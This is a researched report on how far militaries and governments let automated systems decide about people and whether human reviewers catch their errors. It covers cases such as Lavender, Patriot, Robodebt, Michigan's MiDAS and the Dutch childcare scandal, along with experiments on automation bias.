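The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. According to Keating's summary, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. One officer told the magazine they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

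The army denied this account in a statement that the Guardian published the same month. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is. Both could be accurate about the quality of review, because the army described what its rules required, while the officers described what they said people did. Either account is hard to verify, since the officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the army's records. If the 10% figure is right, a list of 1,000 people would include about 100 whom the system had marked wrongly. Checking only that each target was a man would remove any women among those 100 but none of the men.

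### Patriot, 2003

Patriot batteries defend troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Their software follows rules that engineers wrote. It tracks and classifies objects on radar and can launch interceptors automatically if the crew choose that setting. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

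Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was probably not working. The battery's crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising general types of threat and had not prepared them well to spot false alarms. The crew could have refused to fire, but they had little basis for doing so with so little time and only the software's classification to go on.

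In a 2005 report on Patriot's record, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. With so many friendly aircraft flying near so many batteries, there were millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Bainbridge accepted automatic responses to such fast threats only if they were reliable, but Patriot did not identify aircraft reliably.

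### What "human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

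The dispute is about the word "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, explains that the policy requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. Supporters of this wording can point out that no single standard would suit both a Patriot missile crew with a minute to decide and a planner with a month. Many campaigners want states to guarantee "meaningful human control" instead, because a commander could satisfy the looser wording by switching on a weapon that attacks hours later, without ever seeing its target.

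Neither phrase specifies how much time a reviewer should have or what evidence they should see. The directive's special approval process applies to weapons, and its definition of an autonomous weapon does not include software that recommends targets. Maven therefore falls largely outside that process, although it contributed to far more strikes in Iran than any weapon that selects its own targets is known to have. The law of war still applies to every strike, whether a person or software proposed the target. In an experiment across nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn studied people's tendency to agree with software. If reviewers have this tendency, requiring a person to decide does not ensure that the person will notice a mistake.

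CSIS reports that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove terms restricting the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude. According to Keating, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026 to oversee the deployment of drones and AI.

### The military case for speed

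Armed forces have good reason to want faster analysis, because they collect far more information than people can examine. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, about 31,000 analysts would have to work every day to keep up with one company's satellites. Without software, most of the images would go unseen, including some that would show a planner that a target had become a school.

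Speed also matters because targets move. A mobile missile launcher can fire and leave within minutes, and an attack based on an hour-old report may miss it or hit whoever is there now. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, says that faster AI-enabled intelligence has made possible missions that his forces could not have carried out years ago. American officials also worry that China or another adversary could act first if it adopts AI faster. Slower methods can also be inaccurate. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which investigators attributed to errors by overwhelmed personnel.

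This case is much stronger for moving targets and incoming missiles than for a building that has stood in the same place for years. Staff can check fixed sites carefully in the weeks before an attack, even if commanders want to strike hundreds of them on the first day, before the enemy can hide its weapons or retaliate.

Faster targeting doesn't necessarily bring victory closer. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, and that by July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success.

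Supporters also hope that AI will reduce civilian deaths, but the public evidence for this is weak. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced the technology, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on preventing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of a strike afterwards, because a military that doesn't check cannot tell whether its tools are helping. Lewis added that militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

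## How far do governments let software decide about people?

Governments let software issue some decisions about people without an official reading them first. More often, software recommends a decision or picks whom to investigate. Public registers now list thousands of government AI systems, but they contain little information about how closely officials follow the software's recommendations. The best-documented failures came mostly from simple fixed rules. They lasted from nearly two years to more than a decade, and in each case people had objected well before the government stopped.

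### Deciding, signing and ranking

Software can issue a decision itself, propose one for an official to sign, or rank people so that inspectors know whose file to open first.

| | Software decides alone | An official signs | Software ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Michigan's fraud findings, 2013–2015 | An investigator confirms a flagged case | Risk scores for Dutch childcare benefit |
| Tax | Routine German income tax assessments | An auditor accepts a proposed correction | Tax returns scored for audit |
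| Immigration | Eligibility approvals for some visitors to Canada | A British caseworker decides after an automatic check of tax records | A British visa-sorting tool, 2015–2020 |
| Policing | Speeding fines based purely on camera evidence | An officer acts on a facial recognition match | Tools that sort threats by urgency |

Canada's visa software can approve a routine applicant's eligibility, but only an officer can refuse an applicant. This protects applicants, because anyone the software does not approve still gets a human decision. The protection is weaker if officers treat the lack of automatic approval as a bad sign.

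Software that only ranks people affects what the authority learns about them, even though ranking seems the least intrusive use because it never refuses anyone anything. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 benefit claimants, and 2% of the claims in each contain an error. Inspectors open 1,000 files in the first district and find 20 errors, then open 200 in the second and find 4. If a new model learns from these records and treats every unopened file as correct, the first district will appear to have five times as many errors, and inspectors who follow the model's ranking will go back there. Campaigners raised this kind of objection to the British visa tool, which used nationality to sort applicants, and the Home Office dropped it in 2020 after they challenged it in court.

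### What the registers count

The latest US inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI in federal agencies in 2025, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The Forum reports growth of 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, because they use different totals for 2024. Some of the growth comes only from better reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in its use of AI, its spokeswoman told the trade publication FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

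Agencies classed 445 of the uses, about 12%, as "high-impact", a category for AI that serves as "the principal basis" for decisions with serious consequences. These uses must meet minimum risk-management standards. According to Brookings, agencies left out some of the required information about these safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation. An agency may have a safeguard without describing it, so this is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of missing safeguards.

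The words "principal basis" also leave agencies a lot of room. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not. Including these would make the high-impact category a quarter larger. Brookings also matched entries across two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status, among them tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to establish whether a system plays any part in a decision than whether it is the principal basis. Her test would cover far more systems, including many that hardly matter, but it would be harder to evade.

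Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, is much smaller. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). It had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by the time of OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. A later private tally, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, counted 136 records from 73 public bodies. The British and American totals cannot be compared, because the American one includes research projects and office tools that do not affect any particular person.

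Both registers leave out some of the most sensitive uses. The American inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and omits any AI introduced by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. In Britain, registration is mandatory for central government but only recommended for other public bodies such as councils, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets departments withhold details that might prejudice law enforcement or help people to cheat. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but they apply most often to policing and fraud detection, where a mistake can seriously harm the person concerned.

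The American inventory can also miss uses of general-purpose chatbots. More than three-quarters of the largest American agencies have given one to at least 10,000 employees, an official told FedScoop. The White House budget office, OMB, compiles the inventory, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) doesn't require agencies to list common commercial products individually unless the use is high-impact. If a caseworker asks a chatbot whether a claimant's story sounds credible, that use may therefore not appear in the inventory. British records have a field for how often and how widely a tool is used, but the totals for both registers count every entry once, whatever its scale.

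There is little evidence so far that governments let AI agents decide about people. In April 2026 South Korea's science ministry announced a plan to develop agents for administrative work. According to Global Government Forum, the agent it had already deployed collects news about AI and sends officials an analysis every morning. Global Government Forum also reported that the US State Department was interested in agents that could "take action" for its staff. These reports describe plans and an assistant for officials, and an agent that refused benefits or visas would be a much larger step.

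### Australia: four years of averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they declared. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, usually a year. The software spread the income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her income for the year is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The software therefore shows A$500 of undeclared income for each fortnight she earned nothing. The calculation works for people who earn a steady wage all year, but they are the least likely to need benefits.

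The agency then left the person to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips more than five years old. One casual worker told a Senate committee that officials had instructed them to guess their earnings, and that payslips later did not change the resulting debt. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces the committee's report.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

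In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the social services department that averaging did not comply with the law, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, which summarises the findings of a royal commission. The commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice to the agency designing the scheme, although the department did later raise the need for new legislation. By Christmas 2016 the agency was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about as many as its staff had previously handled in a year.

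From 2016, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions rejected debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted them in 114, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Each rejection helped the person who had appealed, but the agency kept using the method. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Officials misled the Ombudsman, and the scheme's defenders later cited the inquiry as independent support.

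Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato then challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The agency cancelled Masterton's debt after she sued, so her case ended without a ruling on averaging. Amato's case continued and led the government to stop raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning. Days later, the government consented to a court order that such a debt had no valid basis.

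### Michigan: 22 months of automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The software followed "logic trees", or chains of fixed rules, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). It averaged wages over a quarter, which created the same kind of false discrepancy as Robodebt. The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire to answer within ten days, according to the federal court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Certain multiple-choice answers, or a failure to reply, led to a finding of fraud.

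In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June and did not cancel its findings until September 2015. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The Michigan Supreme Court describes both cases in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

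The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The table shows that many wrong findings remained despite human involvement. It doesn't show that investigators halved the error rate, because they may have received different kinds of cases. An earlier release from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps to explain why so many errors remained. At that stage, 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement stemmed from quarterly averages. An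 investigator who saw only the same averages could not have spotted the error.

A reversal did not always mean that the person had been paid the right amount. The agency said that in most reversed cases it had overpaid someone who had not intended to cheat. The often-quoted 93% error rate, which appears in Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, seems to come from an earlier stage of the review.

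FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. That month, claimants and their supporters sued in federal court, and local journalists reported on the false accusations over the summer. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings on 28 August 2015, according to the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). It is hard to tell whether the lawsuit, the press or the backlog influenced that decision most. The state's auditors were not the decisive influence, since their report came out the following February.

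### The Netherlands: a rule that the courts upheld

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks the claims later. For years it demanded back the whole year's benefit from parents who could not document all of their own contribution. Parents with €15,000 in childcare costs and 80% coverage, for example, received €12,000 and had to pay €3,000 themselves. If they could prove only €2,800 of that, the authority could demand back the full €12,000, although a proportionate correction would have been €160.

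Fixed rules produced the debts, but officials used machine learning to help choose which claims to examine. From 2013, a model trained on past cases scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials were not told why a score was high. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

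The government estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000. The strict repayment rule had been in use since about 2005. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group that August, but most were still waiting for it two years later.

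In Australia and Michigan, people went to court to stop their governments, but the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. By then, journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL had been publishing evidence of the harm for more than a year, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had repeatedly demanded documents. A parliamentary inquiry criticised ministers, officials, parliament and judges in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the following month.

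### Simple rules and political choices

None of these failures required advanced technology. A clerk could have done Robodebt's averaging with a calculator, and the Dutch repayment rule would have been just as harsh if staff had applied it by hand. Of the major parts of the three cases, only the Dutch risk model used machine learning.

Political pressure contributed to all three. Australia's government expected to recover more than A$1 billion, and the royal commission heard of a "powerful drive for savings". Michigan's agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 financial crisis, and auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments, as Carr recounts. Dutch politicians demanded a crackdown after news broke in 2013 that gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to claim benefits fraudulently.

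Both politicians and automation contributed to Robodebt's failure. Australian officials had used income averaging before, but seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. Automation made it easy to use on hundreds of thousands of people and removed the staff who might have asked an obvious question about a particular case. Robodebt's critics could work out the formula and show why it was wrong, but similar mistakes could be harder to find in a learned model.

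### When a human signature counts in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most to governments. German law, for example, allows fully automatic tax assessments. Policing falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

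An authority cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a person sign off on an automated decision. Guidance from Europe's data protection regulators requires the reviewer to consider the relevant evidence and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Experiments with civil servants test how well reviewers do this. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though the researcher Ben Green doubts that people can fulfil such duties.

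The SCHUFA case extended Article 22 to some scores even when a person makes the final decision. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had calculated the score, and argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA, which could.

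The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly". If officials refuse 95% of the people with a bad score, they may be following the score blindly, or the score may be very accurate, so a court would also need to know what else they looked at. The American "principal basis" test has the same problem, but there the agency first decides whether its own system meets the test.

How the ruling applies to ranking is less clear. If a risk score leads almost automatically to a stopped benefit, the reasoning in SCHUFA fits well. If the score only triggers an inspection and officials then clear most people, the authority can argue that nothing significant has happened yet. The Dutch case shows why that argument is weak, because an inspection under the all-or-nothing rule could cost a family a year's benefits over a missing receipt.

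Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU but loosened the one on automated decisions in 2025. The new law allows such decisions more widely, with stricter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People can still contest a decision and ask for human intervention, but more of the protection now depends on them complaining afterwards.

### Time to intervene, if someone listens

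Robodebt's managers had time to carry out every step of an intervention, because the scheme ran for more than four years, whereas the Spanish grid collapsed in under 90 seconds. They could also have paused the notices without endangering anyone. Bainbridge advised shutting down easily stopped processes when something goes wrong. These agencies could have done so, but the information on their own screens gave them little reason to.

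A grid operator can see the voltage rise, but an agency that averages incomes sees only a discrepancy between two records and the resulting debt. The evidence of an error is in the claimant's memory and old payslips, so the agency has to hear from the people it has harmed. Broe did not see his notice in time, and many others lacked the money, records or confidence to object. An agency that judges a scheme by the money it recovers will also count a false debt as a success until someone disproves it.

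Such a system can look accurate when few people appeal. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 false debt notices a week and 2% of the recipients appeal. Even if all 20 win, the agency can report that 98% of its decisions stood. To find the real error rate, it would have to check a random sample of the uncontested debts, or all of them, as Michigan eventually did with its backlog.

Errors that unfold slowly for the government can quickly harm the people affected. The time to harm, meaning the time between a system's error and damage that can no longer be prevented, can be a few weeks for someone whose rent depends on the next payment. Delaying collection gives that person more time to be heard. Michigan agreed in 2017 to delay collection during appeals and to send fraud findings by post as well as email, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches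 agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a clear path to review, publication of the rules that software follows, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that the Australian agency identify tribunal rulings with wider significance and bring them to senior officials, so that a successful appeal could lead to a change in the rule.

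Repairing the damage has taken much longer than causing it. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered Robodebt claimants, according to SBS. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that payments to those who asked for an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme started.

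## Do human supervisors notice when an automated system is wrong?

Michigan's investigators used the same misleading averages as the software. In experiments, however, people often miss errors even when they have accurate evidence, especially if the system is usually right or its mistake looks well supported. People also reject good advice, and in at least one recent trial this led to more wrong answers than following bad advice did.

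### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose a bank's software rates a fraudulent payment as safe, and the analyst who reviews it lets it through. Three mechanisms could explain this.

| Mechanism | What the analyst does | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Sees that the payment looks odd, but trusts the score | It occurs even when contrary evidence is in plain view |
| Reduced monitoring (complacency) | Stops opening account histories because the software is nearly always right | It shrinks when the person has no other work, or when the system often fails |
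| Rarity | Opens every history, but has not seen a theft for weeks and overlooks the signs | It occurs without any automation |

The three mechanisms overlap in practice. Any of them could cause an *omission error*, in which someone misses a problem that the system did not flag. A *commission error*, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the system, is clearer evidence of automation bias.

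Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both problems through attention, whereas earlier work had mostly treated them separately. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The review also found that experts are susceptible as well as beginners, and that training does not easily remove the problem.

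Checking a reliable system less closely can be sensible. An analyst who rechecks every payment that the software marks as safe has less time for the doubtful ones. Reducing checks is a mistake only when it goes further than the system's record justifies, which is hard for the person doing the job to judge.

### A flight simulator with an unreliable assistant

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1999, and it also appears in Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker.

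Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Misses among the six unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
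| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |

The automated aid improved the overall score, but students who had it missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught the errors by glancing at the gauges or map.

Skitka concluded that automation itself had made the students less vigilant. The comparison does not quite establish this for the missed events, because the rarity of unannounced events could also have contributed. Students without the aid had to find all 100 events themselves, so they were always looking, while students with the aid rarely met an event it had not announced.

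Blind faith is also a poor explanation, because the students who used the aid relied on it heavily even though they underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors.

Pilots make mistakes similar to those of students in laboratory experiments, who have little to lose. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised airliners in simulated flights and found that they were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. Supervisors may therefore be honest but wrong about what they checked.

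### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best recent trials with language models involve doctors. Medicine is not one of the four sectors this report covers, but its trials use professionals and cases with known answers, which are harder to find in banking or defence.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources. After rating whether each source supported the model's answer, the doctor could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

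In 48 of the decisions, the doctor had started with the right answer and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these, or 65%. What they thought of the citations made a large difference:

- When they saw no supporting citation, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases.
- When they thought that at least one citation supported the model, they kept it in only 8 of 23.

These groups are small, and the doctors rated the citations after seeing the model's answer. Doctors who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its sources more favorably, so the difference does not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. It still suggests that a wrong answer is much harder to resist when it cites a plausible source than when it cites none.

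The format of the advice can matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting a model's diagnosis of radiology cases. When the model was wrong, doctors who received a list of possible diagnoses followed its top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, even though the list showed them alternatives. Doctors who received the standard format or step-by-step reasoning followed the model's wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time.

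*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment that found an even stronger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

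### The same mistake can look common or rare

Trials report very different rates of automation bias, partly because they use different denominators. In two pathology studies, specialists examined tissue with AI advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) was a randomised trial of a system for lung disease. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells.

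| Study | Times wrong advice did harm | Share of all decisions | Share of decisions in which it could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 | 2.3% of 736 | 35% of 48 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 12 | 0.2% of 5,264 | At least 10%, since 120 predictions were wrong |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 38 | 6.8% of 560 | Unknown |

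The dermatology total is 17 rather than 23 because in six cases the doctor abandoned a right answer even though the model's answer was also right. The lung figure is a minimum because some of the 120 wrong predictions were probably for cases the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

The share of all decisions is useful to a hospital because it shows how many patients were harmed, but someone relying on doctors to catch the system's errors needs the last column. The lung system was wrong in only 2.3% of cases, so overall harm would have been small even if the pathologists had followed it every time.

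*Stuck on Suggestions* also reports that changes of mind across the threshold introduced more errors than they corrected, as wrong advice reversed 38 right judgements and correct advice fixed 29 wrong ones. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

### Distrust of good advice

In 171 decisions in the dermatology trial, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right. The doctors adopted the model's answer in 110 of these. They missed the right answer in the other 61 because they distrusted the model, and lost 17 correct answers in other decisions by deferring to its wrong advice.

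From these counts, the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Doctors were right in 82.6% using their own judgement, so they would have done better by copying every answer. A human reviewer therefore does not always add accuracy. But these percentages count a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one, and doctors who copied every answer would not notice if the model later got worse.

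Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found both tendencies in a much larger experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a suggestion, which could be right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and changed their answer 23% of the time.

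People with the least background in AI switched their answers after about 20% of AI suggestions, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to replace suspicion with confidence, while further knowledge seems to make people more selective. However, these rates include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure how willing people were to follow AI advice, not how often they were wrong to do so.

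The participants were ordinary members of the public who had completed five practice rounds. Horowitz and Kahn argue that they fairly represent the relatively junior personnel who do such work. This is doubtful, because military operators train for much longer, and participants who did better in practice were less inclined to switch. When the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, participants followed a human more often than an AI system, so the study gives no general support to the idea that people defer to machines more than to each other.

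In three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to accept advice that fitted an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers thought had made them more alert to discrimination.

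This kind of selective deference would be hard to detect from an override rate. An official who rejects 10% of a system's recommendations looks independent, even if nearly all the rejections benefit one group of applicants.

### Why good reviewers learn to doubt themselves

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets five wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and objects to 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer then raises three correct objections (5 × 0.6) and about 20 false alarms (995 × 0.02). Only three of about 23 objections, or 13%, are right.

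The reviewer is acting reasonably and judges 98% of the sound decisions correctly, but there are so many sound decisions that false alarms outnumber the real errors. If the system made more errors, a larger share of the same reviewer's alarms would be correct.

| Errors per 1,000 cases | Correct objections | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 61% |
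| 5 | 3 | 20 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 3% |

A reviewer who learns the outcome of each objection will find that the system is usually right when they disagree with it, and may reasonably become more cautious. If they object only when they are very sure, they might catch 30% of the errors and wrongly flag 0.2% of the sound decisions. With five errors, that means 1.5 correct objections and two false alarms. A much higher share of their objections is now right (43%), but they miss 3.5 errors instead of two.

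In the original example, raising all 23 objections produces between six and seven false alarms for every error caught. This caution is worthwhile if missing an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm. That may easily be true for a bank that delays a sound payment by an hour while it checks, but it may not be true for a grid operator who disconnects a sound power plant.

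Managers can unintentionally discourage useful objections, for example by asking a reviewer to justify 20 false alarms but never mentioning the three errors they caught. Some reviewers get no feedback on either. Seeded-error tests help because the organisation plants the errors itself and can tell reviewers when they were right to object.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Software that checks people's work can also raise so many warnings that people dismiss the ones that matter. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed that amount into the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended value.

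At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning they could. Limits that could not be overridden stopped $248 billion of the basket. A last pop-up then showed a remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

A trading program blocked another $7 billion, then began splitting the rest into smaller orders to sell over the day. Further automatic controls suspended 242 of these orders. By the time the trader cancelled the remainder at 09:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The bank lost $48 million.

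The people who were supposed to watch the trading did not stop it either. The team that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error because staff were on leave. That desk mainly watched clients' orders, and it did not pass on the 284 alerts from the basket. While the shares were still being sold, the bank was checking newswires to find out why prices were falling. A separate team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed the desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

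This case is nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the software's warnings were right and the trader dismissed them. As in the flight simulator, though, the information needed to spot the mistake was on the screen. A single sentence stating that the order was thousands of times larger than usual would have been more informative than the list of 711 warnings.

The FCA criticised both the design of the pop-up and the monitoring. The most important missing control was an automatic limit on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had since 2013. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it a further £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

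### Are fairly reliable systems the most dangerous to supervise?

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that supervision is most hazardous when a system is very reliable but still imperfect. People watch a system closely when it often fails, but as it improves, they come to assume that it will work and stop checking. Errors are then too rare to keep people alert but still common enough to do harm. Once the system is almost perfect, their inattention hardly matters.

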